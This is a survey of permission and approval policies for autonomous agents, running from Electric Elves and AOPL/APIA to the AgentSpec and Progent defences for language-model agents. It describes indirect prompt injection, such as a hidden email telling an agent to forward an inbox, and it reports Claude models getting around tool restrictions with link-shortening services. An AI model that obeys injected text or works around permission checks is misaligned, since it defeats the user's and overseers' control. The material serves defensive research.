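After the MDP replaced the decision trees, the agents repeated none of the four blunders. A wrong cancellation now carried a heavy penalty, so Friday asked before canceling, and one long delay scored better than several short ones. The remaining mistakes were mostly small, such as handing over a decision a few minutes earlier than necessary. Group members ordered lunch through Friday so often that the owner of a local Subway restaurant talked of marketing to computers, and they sent very few emails about late arrivals.

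The team also reported problems that its reward function did not include. Users felt they had less privacy because Friday tracked their location and posted it on a web page. The use of credit card numbers for lunch orders raised a security concern. Some people began arriving a minute or two early in case their Friday decided they were late and delayed the meeting. The model predicted users' movements without accounting for how users adapted to the agent.

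Electric Elves was used for much longer than TRAC or KAoS were in the published accounts, and its use shows that people could tolerate an assistant that decided for itself when to ask. It is weaker evidence that calculating when to ask works better than following rules. The users belonged to the group that built the system and included the paper's authors, and nobody compared it with hand-written approval rules. The trees that failed were learned rules, which a person might have noticed and corrected if they had been visible. Scerri and colleagues also acknowledge that subjective feedback made it hard to tell whether the agents' decisions were optimal.

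### User-based and agent-based autonomy

*Adjustable Autonomy Challenges in Personal Assistant Agents* (Maheswaran, Tambe and colleagues, 2003) is a position paper by researchers from both Electric Elves and TRAC, including Karen Myers of TRAC. It considers how an agent should choose who makes a decision, whether itself, its user or another agent, and presents two formulations, user-based and agent-based autonomy. TRAC's permission and consultation requirements fit the user-based formulation, since a person states in advance which decisions to keep. Friday's strategies fit the agent-based one.

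The main argument for user-based autonomy is that the rules are explicit. A user who has written "ask me before cancelling anything with the director" can read the rule, show it to a colleague and predict what it will do. The rule also applies when the agent is confident that it should cancel. But someone has to foresee the case. Tambe might well have written a rule about the director if he had thought of it, but fewer people would think to forbid a fiftieth delay.

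An agent that calculates when to ask can handle a case nobody listed, provided its states and rewards describe that case. It can also weigh the user's better judgement against the time of six people in a meeting room. But both abilities depend on the numbers being right. In the worked example, the user was out of the building and Friday acted alone because it valued its own decision at 15. If that decision was really a disastrous cancellation worth −50, Friday would still have made it. Scerri and colleagues found that their chosen settings lay in ranges where small errors changed Friday's behaviour little, but outside those ranges its plans could change abruptly. Their model also treated each decision in isolation, although a user with several questions waiting is less likely to answer any of them promptly.

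Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020) later addressed part of this problem with an agent that learns from experience how competent it is at different levels of autonomy, and considers the burden of human help when choosing among them. They report experiments on robot delivery and autonomous driving. Such an agent relies less on a designer's guess about its abilities, but it still has to get the experience somewhere, and a user would not want it to make unwanted cancellations in order to learn.

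How much an agent needs to calculate also depends on how much its situation varies. The auctions for research talks were much alike, and the group found that three lines of code could replace the MDP by giving the human team leader a chance to choose and then letting the agent decide. In three recorded auctions, this fixed rule closed the bidding with 26, 20 and 23 percent of the available time left, compared with 25, 14 and 29 percent under the MDP. For meetings, no single strategy did reasonably well in every combination of place and importance. Users' constraints were the natural supplement there, because a user could reserve the few decisions that mattered most to her and leave the timing of the rest to Friday.

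## AOPL and APIA: policies in a logic the agent plans with

Users of Electric Elves could forbid Friday from taking an action in particular states, and its planner then chose only plans that could not break the ban. Gelfond and Lobo (2008) introduced a more general version of this idea in *Authorization and Obligation Policies in Dynamic Systems*. In their language, AOPL (Authorization and Obligation Policy Language), a policy is a set of logical rules that the agent reasons with as it plans. Most of the later work on AOPL comes from Daniela Inclezan and her students at Miami University in Ohio.

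### Rules with exceptions

An AOPL policy accompanies a description of the agent's world, which lists the possible actions and the facts that actions can change. The policy's rules take these forms:

| Rule | Meaning when the condition holds |
|---|---|
| permitted(e) if condition | The agent may do e |
| ¬permitted(e) if condition | The agent may not do e |
| obl(e) if condition | The agent must do e |
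| obl(¬e) if condition | The agent must refrain from e |
| ¬obl(e) if condition | The agent need not do e |

These are strict rules, which have no exceptions. Adding a label and the word "normally" makes a rule defeasible, so that other rules can override it. Gelfond and Lobo's example concerns military officers, who may not command a mission they have authorized, and colonels, who may:

- d₁: normally ¬permitted(assume_command(C, M)) if authorized(C, M)
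- d₂: normally permitted(assume_command(C, M)) if colonel(C)
- prefer(d₂, d₁)

The last line gives the colonels' rule precedence. A strict rule needs no such line, because it always overrides a defeasible rule that contradicts it.

AOPL lets an author write an exemption as a separate rule, which TRAC did not. A supervisor who normally forbids robots to abandon surveys can add an exception for medical emergencies without changing the general rule. A condition can also compare two quantities. For example, an author could let a robot switch tasks when an emergency's severity exceeds the priority of the robot's current task, a comparison that KAoS could not make without outside help.

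Software works out what a policy implies by translating it into answer set programming (ASP). In ASP, a programmer writes facts and rules, and a program called a solver finds the sets of conclusions that satisfy them all, called answer sets. If the two officer rules were strict, a colonel who had authorized a mission would be both allowed and forbidden to command it, and the solver would find no answer set. If both rules were defeasible, with no preference between them, the solver would find two answer sets, one for each verdict.

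### When no rule applies

Suppose a policy permits an agent named Alice to greet her colleague Bob if he is not busy, or if he is busy and she has knocked on his door. If Bob is busy and Alice has not knocked, neither rule applies, so the policy neither permits nor forbids the greeting.

| Situation | What the policy implies | Greeting Bob is |
|---|---|---|
| Bob is not busy | Permitted | Strongly compliant |
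| Bob is busy and Alice has not knocked | Nothing | Weakly compliant |
| Bob is busy, and a strict rule bans greeting a busy supervisor, which he is | Not permitted | Non-compliant |

Gelfond and Lobo's definition of weak compliance requires only that the policy not forbid the action. Inclezan (2023), in *An ASP Framework for the Refinement of Authorization and Obligation Policies*, proves that every strongly compliant action is therefore weakly compliant too. She calls actions that are weakly but not strongly compliant "underspecified". An agent either complies with an obligation or does not, with no middle case.

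TRAC and KAoS settled such cases with a default modality. AOPL leaves them undecided, so an agent that uses it needs another way to decide whether it may act.

### How an APIA agent plans

Meyer and Inclezan (2021), in *APIA*, supply one. Their architecture for policy-aware intentional agents combines AOPL with an earlier design, AIA, which Blount, Gelfond and Balduccini (2015) present in *A Theory of Intentions for Intelligent Agents* as a precise, executable refinement of the BDI approach. An AIA agent keeps track of its goal, its current activity (a plan together with the goal it serves) and how many steps of the activity it has completed. It repeats four steps:

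1. It interprets its observations. If something unexpected has happened, it infers an event that it did not see.
2. It finds its next intended action. It continues its activity if this may still achieve the goal, and stops the activity if not, or if the goal is no longer active. If it has a goal but no activity, it chooses or plans one. Otherwise it waits.
3. It attempts the action and records the attempt.
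4. It observes the world again and records the result.

Policies affect the second step. Whoever controls the agent can assign it the goal policy_compliant(f) instead of f. This goal is true only if f is true and the agent's actions have met a minimum level of compliance. A plan that reaches f through a forbidden action doesn't achieve the goal, so the agent has no reason to start it. KAoS might have let a robot drive for forty minutes before blocking it at a bridge, whereas an APIA agent that knew of the ban would have looked for another road from the start.

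Only future steps count. If the agent had to break a rule earlier, it can still make compliant plans afterwards.

The controller sets how strict the agent is. Meyer and Inclezan add special actions that cancel the effect of a questionable step on compliance, and each mode determines whether the agent may use them freely, only when it has no better plan, or never. There are six modes for authorizations:

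| Mode | Actions the policy doesn't cover | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|
| Paranoid | Never | Never |
| Cautious | Only if necessary | Never |
| Subordinate | Freely | Never |
| Best effort | Only if necessary | Only if necessary |
| Subordinate when possible | Freely | Only if necessary |
| Utilitarian | Freely | Freely |

Paranoid mode amounts to a prohibitive default and subordinate mode to a permissive one. Obligations have five separate modes. In three of them, the agent honours all duties, honours them when possible, or ignores them. The other two are stricter about either duties to act or duties to refrain. For example, an agent in "permit omissions" mode may skip a required action if it has no other way to reach its goal, but it never does something it must refrain from.

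### Alice goes to greet Bob

Meyer and Inclezan illustrate the modes in an office with four rooms in a row. Alice starts in the first, Bob is in the last, and her goal is to greet him. In the simplest example, the policy permits everything, and she walks through three doors and greets him.

In the second example, Alice sets off believing that Bob is free, and learns in the third room that he is busy. Greeting him without knocking is now only weakly compliant. In utilitarian mode, she carries on. In paranoid mode, she abandons the activity, makes a new plan that includes knocking, and then greets him. Best effort mode produces the same behaviour here, but in that mode she would have greeted him even if knocking had been impossible.

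The third example makes Bob Alice's supervisor and adds the strict ban on greeting a busy supervisor. In paranoid mode, Alice finds no acceptable plan and waits for the situation to change. In best-effort mode, she breaks the ban and greets him because no compliant plan would achieve her goal. Best-effort mode therefore puts the goal ahead of the policy, though its name doesn't make this obvious.

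In the last example, Bob's room is a private office that Alice normally may not enter. Since she knows this from the start, a paranoid Alice recognizes that the goal is futile before she acts. All four examples concern authorizations, so they do not show how the obligation modes work.

### Who selects the goal

Two actions change an agent's goal. Select(G) makes G the active goal, and abandon(G) ends the agent's intention to achieve it. *An ASP Methodology for Understanding Narratives about Stereotypical Activities* (2018) lists both as "mental actions", alongside starting and stopping an activity. In APIA, however, Meyer and Inclezan classify them as exogenous, meaning that they come from outside the agent, and assign them to the controller. Alice waits in the first room until she observes that someone has selected her goal.

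No APIA policy can govern this decision. Meyer and Inclezan restrict policies to the agent's own actions, which excludes `select` and `abandon`. They also define compliance only for physical actions, so a policy doesn't apply to starting an activity either. The architecture plans with its policies more thoroughly than TRAC did, but it has no rule about goals.

News of twelve injured people would change the survey robot's beliefs but not its goal. The robot would continue the survey until the controller selected the rescue. It cannot adopt a new goal alone, so no rule requiring sign-off is needed, but it cannot propose a goal either. The control loop has no step for telling the controller about an emergency or about a goal that has become futile. Postponing the survey would also be difficult, because Blount and his colleagues left the case of an agent with several intended goals to future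 work.

### Approval as a fact about the world

Human approval is not a primitive of AOPL. The language has permissions, obligations and preferences, so an author has to represent approval as an ordinary fact. "Get approval before adopting a rescue" might become two rules (an illustration, not from the AOPL papers):

- ¬permitted(adopt(T)) if rescue(T), ¬approved(T)
- obl(request_approval(T)) if rescue(T), proposed(T), ¬approved(T)

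These policies resemble the two-part version in KAoS. AOPL accepts them if the domain description includes "adopt" as an action. However, a developer would have to make adoption the agent's own action and extend APIA's compliance rules to cover it.

Planning adds a difficulty that KAoS did not have, because the supervisor's answer is not one of the agent's actions. If the domain description makes approval an effect of asking, the planner will treat approval as guaranteed. If it doesn't, the agent cannot find a compliant plan for the rescue, and in a strict mode it will wait. It may not even ask for approval, because APIA uses obligations to judge plans for reaching a goal, and here there is no plan to judge. The controller could avoid this by first giving the robot the goal of having asked.

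### Finding faults in a policy

Inclezan's 2023 method tests a policy before an agent uses it. She labels every rule and attaches the English sentence it came from, so the solver can identify which sentences cause a fault for a chosen action and state.

| Fault | What causes it |
|---|---|
| Inconsistency | The policy both permits and forbids the action |
| Ambiguity | Two defeasible rules disagree and neither has precedence |
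| Underspecification | No rule permits or forbids the action |
| Conflicting obligations | The agent must both do the action and refrain from it |
| Unauthorized duty | The agent must do something that it is not permitted to do |

To illustrate the last of these, Inclezan adds a rule to the officer policy: an officer must command a mission if a superior orders it. An officer who authorized that mission then has a duty to command it even though the policy forbids it. Inclezan gives this conflict the highest of three urgency levels. The second is for an action that the policy permits but also obliges the agent not to take, and the third is for a duty to do something underspecified. APIA had treated the first two combinations as contradictions that make a policy unusable. Inclezan reports them to the policy's author, who can decide which sentence to change. KAoS could also detect a duty that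 conflicted with a ban, without needing a particular state.

She also objects to how Gelfond and Lobo handled the colonels example. The original sentences sounded strict but contradicted each other, so Gelfond and Lobo made them defeasible. In practice, whoever encodes the policy would make that choice, and that person may know less about the army than the policy's author does.

The report on underspecification seems the most useful for approval rules. TRAC-style rules often had easily missed gaps, such as a requirement that lapsed when a truck lost its radio signal. Given the state "no radio contact", Inclezan's method would report that adopting a rescue was underspecified and name the unmet condition. But someone has to think of testing that state or have software check every state, and the method can't report missing rules about actions left out of the domain description. Inclezan left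 building a usable tool for policy authors to future work.

### Putting a price on violations

*Penalization Framework For Autonomous Agents Using Answer Set Programming* (Tummala, 2023) proposed penalizing agents for breaking rules. Each violation would add between one and three points, and an agent would choose the plan with the lowest total unless it had an emergency goal, such as saving a life. The paper was a short research plan without results. Tummala and Inclezan (2025) develop the proposal fully in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, where a policy can contain statements of the form penalty(r, p), meaning that breaking rule r adds p points.

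The work replaced a cruder scheme by Harders and Inclezan, whose "Risky" agents took the shortest plan and ignored the policy. These agents treated driving through a pedestrian crossing and slightly exceeding the speed limit as equally acceptable. Inclezan, Harders and Tummala (2024) had also worked on a framework for defining modes such as "Risky".

The new scheme has two modes. In non-emergency mode, the agent minimizes penalties first and uses travel time to break ties. In emergency mode, it reverses that order. In one test, a self-driving car had to cross a small city. The emergency plan took 30 units of time and incurred 15 penalty points for speeding on all four stretches of road and ignoring a "Do not enter" sign. The non-emergency plan took 67 units, broke no rules and included a stop for a school bus.

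Tummala and Inclezan let an agent break a sign-off rule and take a penalty, even if the rule is strict. In AOPL, "strict" means that no exception can stop the rule from applying. Suppose that abandoning a survey without approval carries a penalty of 3 points, and that the robot's only other plan breaks two minor rules at 2 points each. In non-emergency mode, the robot abandons the survey without asking, because 3 is less than 4. Raising the penalty to 50 would change that choice, but if every plan for reaching the goal involved abandoning the survey, the robot would still do it. In emergency mode, the size of the penalty matters only between equally fast plans, so the robot would abandon the survey to save one unit of time even if the penalty were 3,000.

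A missing penalty is worse, because the agent adds points only for rules that have a penalty statement and can break any other rule without penalty. Tummala asked in 2023 whether there should be a default penalty, but the later framework does not include one. He also suggested disabling an agent whose penalties reached a maximum, which would at least limit how many rules it could break.

Tummala and Inclezan recognized that an agent should not be able to break some rules just by accepting a penalty. For rules protecting pedestrians and children on school buses, they assign a high penalty, such as 50 points, and add a hard constraint that rejects any plan incurring it. A policy author could do the same for a rule requiring sign-off. The rule would then hold in both modes, even if that left the agent without a plan. However, because the constraint is separate from the rule, a supervisor who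 reads only the rule about surveys can't tell whether it is absolute. The controllers or policymakers may also remove the constraint, and Tummala and Inclezan suggest replacing it with a top-priority preference in dilemmas where every option harms someone.

Even an absolute rule constrains only the behavior it describes. In one emergency scenario, pedestrians are crossing at the end of a road with a 25 mph limit. The car drives toward them at 85 mph, stops for them as the rule requires, and then drives on at 45 mph in a 15 mph zone. This is an improvement on the earlier Risky agent, which did not stop at all, but most people would still consider it unsafe.

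The choice of mode can matter as much as the rules. Meyer and Inclezan left changing modes mid-activity to future work. *Architecture for Simulating Behavior Mode Changes in Norm-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Glaze and Inclezan, 2025) lets a human controller set the agent's mode and change it later, for instance to a riskier one during an urgent rescue. This is adjustable autonomy, but a mode applies to all the agent's norms, so a controller who only wants an ambulance to exceed the speed limit may also weaken its sign-off rules, unless hard constraints protect them.

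### Explaining a choice by ruling it out

Penalties also let the agent explain its decisions. In *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (July 2026), Merhout and Inclezan answer questions about a decision by forbidding it, rerunning the planner and reporting which rules the new plan breaks. They tested this on a program that schedules hospital nurses under twenty policies. The penalty is 3 points for ignoring a nurse's preference, and 5 points plus one for each missing nurse for understaffing a shift. A hard constraint outside the policy ensures that no shift is empty.

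A user might ask why a nurse, Zelda, had a particular Saturday off. The program adds a constraint that she must not have that day off, and the new schedule incurs a penalty for breaking the policy that she prefers Saturdays off. The explanation is that any other choice would have violated that policy.

Another user asks why Howard was not on the day shift on 8 February. With Howard on that shift, the solver could not find a best schedule in a reasonable time, so the program used the latest schedule after five seconds without a new result. That schedule put a nurse named Yanni on nights against her wishes. The explanation given is that all possible schedules would violate some policy, but an unfinished search does not prove this. A note adds only that other schedules may violate different policies.

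Merhout and Inclezan showed both explanations to twelve people. Nine said that each made sense on first reading. Five wanted more information about Howard's case and three about Zelda's. The survey measured understanding and did not test whether the explanations helped people notice a bad decision.

The same technique could help with sign-off. A TRAC supervisor had to approve or refuse a plan without knowing what the agent would do if refused. If the planner ran again with that plan forbidden, the supervisor could see the alternative and the rules it would break before deciding.

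### What planning with policies costs

Meyer and Inclezan give no timings for APIA, so the best figures come from Tummala and Inclezan, who compared their penalty framework with Harders and Inclezan's earlier one on a computer with a 12th-generation Intel i5 processor. They tested both frameworks in a nine-room building and in the small city, which had fourteen locations and eleven policy rules.

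| Test | Penalty framework | Earlier framework |
|---|---|---|
| Building, 14 scenarios | 0.2–0.4 s | 2.3–3.4 s |
| City, first 10 scenarios | 3.6–5.5 s | 0.6–1.8 s |
| City, last 3 scenarios | 12.6–18.6 s | 0.6–1.2 s |

Planning takes longer in the city because the planner has to choose a speed for every stretch of road, and the last three scenarios offer eleven speeds instead of six. In the first scenario, going from six speeds to eight raised the time from about 4 seconds to 10. Tummala and Inclezan then had the solver skip rules about actions that were physically impossible at a given moment, which cut the time for the last three scenarios to between 4.5 and 6 seconds.

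A KAoS guard needed about ten milliseconds to check a single robot command, while the planner has to find a whole route and compare it with the alternatives. Several seconds is too long for a car reacting to traffic, but it would be acceptable for deciding whether to leave a survey for a rescue, since a robot rarely makes that decision and a human supervisor would probably take longer to answer.

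## AgentSpec and Progent: permission rules for language-model agents

An APIA agent reasons with its policies as it plans, so it can discard a forbidden plan before starting. A language-model agent has no comparable step where a rule could apply. The model, a program trained to produce text, reads the user's request and chooses a tool call, such as sending an email or running some code. Other software carries out the call and adds the result to the text, and the model chooses again until it indicates that the task is finished. A developer can put "ask before spending money" in the model's instructions, but the model may not follow them, and it can choose differently each time it runs. In 2025 two research groups returned to the KAoS arrangement, in which software outside the agent's decision process checks each action the agent attempts.

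### AgentSpec's rules

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, offer a small language for writing such checks. In their example, a user asks an assistant to transfer $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son and regularly receives money, so confirming every transfer would be a nuisance. But the user may later acquire a colleague called Bob. This rule covers both:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
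check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The trigger is the event that starts the check, here an attempted transfer. The conditions come next, and all of them must hold for the rule to take effect. This rule has one condition, in which the exclamation mark means "not". The last part is the enforcement, which here pauses the agent until the user has looked at the transfer.

The rule is short because a developer has written `is_to_family_member` elsewhere, as a Python function that returns true or false. If that function compares only first names, the agent sends the colleague the $100 without asking anyone.

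Besides attempted actions, a rule can respond to a change in the agent's surroundings, such as a car detecting a pedestrian, or to the agent finishing its task. It can use four kinds of enforcement:

| Enforcement | Effect |
|---|---|
| `stop` | Ends the task |
| `user_inspection` | Lets the user decide whether the agent may proceed |
| `invoke_action` | Carries out an action that the rule's author specified |
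| `llm_self_examine` | Tells the model which rule it is about to break and has it choose a corrective action |

User inspection is close to TRAC's permission requirement, but in AgentSpec's formal definition, a refusal ends the task. A TRAC agent went on to its next-best plan, which might lead to the same unwanted result. Ending the task is safer, but a user who objected only to the recipient has to start again. Self-examination lets the agent carry on, but the outcome then depends on the model's judgement.

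By default, AgentSpec allows any action that matches no rule. Wang and colleagues built it into LangChain, a common framework for language-model agents, by intercepting the loop that passes the model's choices to its tools. If the developer has installed the check, the model cannot skip it.

### Tests on code, a robot and a car

Wang and colleagues first tested rules they had written by hand. For an agent that runs Python code, they used 750 risky requests, 30 for each of 25 types of risk. One request was to add a destructive command to a start-up file.

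The agent tried to run code in 422 of these cases. The rules flagged 333 of the programs, and the researchers, playing the user, inspected them and let 58 through as harmless, so about one in six questions to the user was unnecessary. Most of the 89 programs that the rules did not flag came from two categories in which the agent's code turned out not to contain the flaw that the request described. Without those two categories, the rules flagged 91 percent, consistent with the paper's headline figure of over 90 percent. The rules did badly on side-channel vulnerabilities, where a program leaks secrets indirectly, for instance through its timing, and flagged only 3 of 25 programs.

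The second agent controlled a household robot. Without rules, it carried out 79 percent of the instructions that would break or drop something and 69 percent of those that would damage property. With rules, it carried out no hazardous instructions in any of the ten categories, but its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 percent. One rule covered 96 of the 250 hazardous cases by prohibiting the robot from pouring liquid onto things that should stay dry. The third agent drove a car through eight scenarios in which it had previously broken traffic laws or failed to finish its journey. With the rules, it complied in every run.

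The researchers developed their rules from the datasets' descriptions of the risks, using a tenth of the cases as examples and testing on the rest. The results are good evidence that the language can express such rules and that the software applies them, but weaker evidence of how well the rules handle risks that nobody has described beforehand.

The checks took very little time. Loading a rule took 1.4 milliseconds on average, and evaluating its conditions took 2.8 milliseconds for the code agent and 1.1 for the robot. By comparison, the code agent ran for an average of 25.4 seconds and the robot for 9.8. These figures exclude the wait for a user's answer, which could easily be longer than all of these times combined.

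### Rules that a model wrote

Wang and colleagues tried having OpenAI's o1 model write the rules. They gave it a description of the agent and its tools, three sample rules and, for the code agent and the robot, a tenth of the risky cases.

| Agent | How the model's rules performed |
|---|---|
| Code | Caught 87 percent of the risky programs |
| Robot | 96 percent precision, 71 percent recall |
| Car | Prevented violations in 5 of 8 scenarios |

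Precision is the share of blocked actions that were hazardous, and recall is the share of hazards that the rules blocked. The model's rules for the robot rarely blocked harmless actions but missed more than a quarter of the hazards. The paper also gives the 96 percent as the share of hazards stopped, which is hard to reconcile with a recall of 71 percent.

Some of the model's rules were too narrow and others were too broad. Some rules for the code agent protected only the configuration files named in the examples, but not similar ones, and a rule for the robot did not prohibit putting a kettle full of wine on the stove. When told to prevent unsafe pouring, the model banned all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a houseplant. Its rule against collisions made the car stop abruptly for any obstacle within five metres, whereas the hand-written rule adjusted following and overtaking distances.

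A person can at least review these rules before enforcing them. A ban on all pouring is easy to spot, but the more dangerous mistake, a file missing from a list, is much harder to notice.

### Progent: a new policy for each task

Hand-written rules suit an agent that does one kind of work. If an office assistant both summarizes emails and pays bills, a single policy that allows both would give it access to the bank account while it reads email. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write a policy for each task and revise it as the work proceeds.

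AgentSpec and Progent mainly address indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page and the agent follows them when it reads the text while working. The attacker is in effect trying to get the agent to adopt a goal that its user never gave it.

A Progent rule allows or forbids calls to one tool and can set conditions on their arguments, such as an email's recipient. Progent applies rules that forbid before rules that allow, and it blocks any call that no rule covers. When it blocks a call, it normally sends the agent an error message explaining why, though a rule can instead end the run or leave the decision to the user.

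Shi and colleagues follow an agent whose user asks it to do whatever a certain email says:

1. The first policy allows a single search, for an email with the sender and subject that the user named.
2. The email asks for a summary of the user's recent emails, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The policy-writing model proposes a wider policy that also allows reading emails, looking up Slack details and posting messages.
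3. The lookup shows that the user's Slack name is alice. The model narrows the posting rule to messages addressed to alice.
4. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The agent attempts this, but no rule allows it to send email, so Progent blocks the call. The agent then posts the summary as planned.

The policy in the second step got wider and the one in the third got narrower, and Progent treats these changes differently. Before an update takes effect, an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, compares the two policies. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

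A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

Any other update counts as an expansion and needs approval. An update that removes nine permissions and adds one is still an expansion, because it allows a call that the old policy did not.

Between approvals, the agent's permissions can shrink but never grow, a property Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement. It holds even if a malicious email manipulates the policy-writing model, because the solver compares only the policies and doesn't process the email. Progent's model can tighten a policy alone but needs the approver's consent to loosen one. Kaa, by contrast, could loosen a policy by itself whenever its calculation favoured doing so and its own limits allowed it.

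Progent can send expansions of an agent's permissions to a human, accept or deny them all automatically, or apply separate settings to each tool. An organization can also write fixed policies that apply to every task, and no task policy can permit anything they forbid.

### Who approves the expansions

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in banking, Slack, travel and office tasks. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o both as the agent and to write the policies.

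| Setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy only, no updates | 2.5% |
| Updates, all expansions accepted | 1.0% |
| Updates, all expansions denied | Below 1.0% |
| Updates, careful reviewer | 0% |

Agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it. On a second benchmark, ASB, attacks succeeded 70.3 percent of the time without a defence and 3.9 percent with Progent. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used malicious tools whose names and descriptions were so close to those of legitimate tools that Shi and colleagues doubted a person could tell them apart without knowing which to trust. Handwritten rules based on that knowledge reduced the attack success rate to zero.

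Most of the protection on AgentDojo came from the first policy, which the model wrote before the agent had read anything an attacker could have altered. The attack success rate varied somewhat with the model used to write policies, but it stayed below 5 percent for every model tested. It rose only slightly when the researchers planted text telling the policy-writing model to permit the attacker's tools.

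The main results do not depend on human judgement, because they used the setting that accepts every expansion, to represent a careless user. The zero in the last row depends on the assumption that a reviewer never grants unrestricted use of tools such as the one for sending money, and always rejects a malicious address. Real users, especially busy ones, might be less careful.

Only 6 percent of policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions, which suggests that a reviewer would not be overwhelmed, but this percentage doesn't show how many questions the reviewer would get per task. Shi and colleagues also report no running times. Progent uses the model once for each tool call to decide whether the policy may need changing, and again if it does, so it probably adds much more delay than AgentSpec's few milliseconds.

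*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that writing policies by hand is error-prone and that malicious tool results could lead the update mechanism to relax its limits. The solver check only partly addresses the second problem, because it ensures that every relaxation goes to the approver but protects little if the approver accepts everything.

### Two proposals from 2026

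AgentSpec and Progent decide mainly whether a call may go ahead. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, propose a policy function with four possible outcomes:

π(I, a, c, x, s) → {allow, deny, modify, approve} × Ω

"Approve" here means that someone with further authority must approve the action before it is taken. This expresses "ask first" directly, which in KAoS required combining a ban with a duty. Ω is a set of obligations that accompany the outcome, such as keeping a complete record or encrypting stored data. One sample policy keeps confidential customer data in a single region, blocks external network access, and requires human approval for any action with side effects.

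The inputs are the intent behind the work (I), the actor and its authority (a), the capability or provider it would use (c), the context (x) and the state of the system (s). Because intent is an input, the outcome can depend on what an action is for. A policy could allow the survey robot to drive to the village for a road inspection but require approval for the same drive as part of a rescue. However, the intent is a record of what somebody requested, so it would not change if a language model controlling the robot began to pursue something else.

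Sharma and Shah present an architecture and report no experiments with it.

A permission can be reasonable when someone grants it and unreasonable an hour later. Shajari (2026) addresses this problem in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*. Suppose a firm lets an agent trade alone because of how it performed when evaluated in calm markets. If the market is then severely disrupted, those results no longer apply, even though the agent and the firm's policy have not changed. Shajari's system would reduce the agent's authority, perhaps limiting it to smaller positions, trades with human approval, or recommendations only. It could restore the authority when suitable evidence became available, but never beyond a ceiling that the responsible person had set.

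A change to the agent can have the same effect. If the agent learns during deployment, or rewrites its own prompt or memory, the authority the firm granted to the earlier version does not automatically apply to the new one.

Each change in authority gets a new version number, which Shajari calls an epoch. Suppose the system authorizes an order in epoch 41, but the agent's trading limit falls while the order is queued, starting epoch 42. The enforcement software then rejects the order, which needs fresh authorization under the new limit. TRAC checked a plan only when the agent selected it, whereas Shajari adds a check at the last point before an action takes effect. This check would catch the queued order, but not one that had already reached the market.

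Shajari tested the design with scripted scenarios in a simulated trading system. The software denied actions by default, reduced and restored the agent's authority as the evidence changed, ignored irrelevant changes, and rejected outdated orders before they reached the simulated broker. These tests show that the program works as designed in one domain, but not how well evidence from past evaluations predicts when a trading agent will behave badly. Shajari does not claim that the system prevents harmful behaviour in general.

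### Goals that a rule cannot inspect

Like KAoS, AgentSpec and Progent govern actions, not goals. This limit is harder to get around with language-model agents, because a language model has no list of adopted goals like a BDI agent's. In AgentSpec, Wang and colleagues define an agent by its states, actions and observations, a function that interprets observations, and a function that chooses the next action from the user's instruction and the current state. Nothing in this definition corresponds to a goal the agent has adopted.

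If the model writes out a plan, software can search it, but the model's next action may not follow it. Shi and colleagues chose to check tool calls because all of an agent's external effects pass through them, and because a call has a definite structure that the model's reasoning lacks. Checking tool calls therefore detects a changed goal only if the agent acts on it and the action breaks a rule.

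In the Slack example, the policy after the third step lets the agent send alice any message. If the agent gave up on the summary and sent her an advertisement from one of the emails, the policy would still allow every call. Shi and colleagues acknowledge a related gap. Progent cannot stop an attacker from persuading an agent to book one legitimate hotel instead of another, because the user's task requires permission to book hotels. They left two such attacks out of their AgentDojo tests.

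An agent whose call is blocked can also look for another way to do the same thing. Anthropic's October 2026 report on its Claude models, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, sorts the incidents into four categories, two of which are workarounds. Claude got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and it used link-shortening services to evade limits in its web-fetching tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

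A list of forbidden web addresses would miss short links to those sites, while a list of permitted addresses would block short links unless it included the shortening service. Progent's default of blocking whatever no rule permits is therefore the better choice. But its standard error message includes an instruction to try other tools or arguments, which is useful after a mistake and less useful when the agent is looking for a gap in the policy.

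The effects of some tool calls are hard to predict. A call to run Python code may contain a whole program, so AgentSpec's rules have to search the code for signs of danger. One rule looks for a request to a website outside an approved list, combined with a command that prints or writes the result. Wang and colleagues describe this as a first safeguard and note that tracing how data moves through the program would be more accurate. Users can run Progent as a separate program between an agent and its external tools, without changing the agent's code, but in this setup it cannot check tools built into the agent.

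These checks would still be needed alongside rules about goals, because an agent can do harm while pursuing the goal it was given. In September 2026 Anthropic described incidents during cybersecurity exercises in which its models took misaligned actions while trying throughout to solve the exercises. A rule requiring approval for a change of task would not have stopped those actions.

### Requiring approval for a change of plan

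Two of these systems come close to requiring sign-off for a change of task or plan. Sharma and Shah treat a plan as a record separate from the model. Nobody can alter the original intent, each revision of the plan gets its own version, and a change after authorization "may require policy re-evaluation". Policy writers would have to decide which changes require it. The system records the agent's actions separately from the plan, so a reviewer could compare the two.

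Progent has a working check that sometimes achieves the same thing. The email in its example gave the agent new work that it could not do until the approver accepted a wider policy. But the approver would review a list of tools and arguments that didn't state that the agent was taking on a new task. Policy expansions also don't match changes of task very well. The agent may need a new permission for its existing task, such as writing to a second recipient, and it may be able to start a different task with the permissions it already has.

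Under Progent, an agent can abandon a task without permission by making no more tool calls. AgentSpec can apply a rule when the agent declares that it has finished, and this rule might detect an abandoned task. User inspection would achieve little at that point, because the task also ends if the user refuses. Self-examination could send the agent back to work if the model agreed that the work was incomplete.

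A developer could combine the two systems, though neither paper tests this, by giving the agent a tool for changing its task and writing an AgentSpec rule that makes the user inspect every call to that tool. Progent would add the permissions for the new task only after the user had agreed. An agent that changed its goal without using the tool would still have only the permissions for its old task. This would prevent less if the two tasks needed many of the same permissions. If a language model controlled the survey robot, the robot could not collect medical supplies for a rescue that nobody had approved, but it could still drive to the village, because a road survey needs permission to drive.
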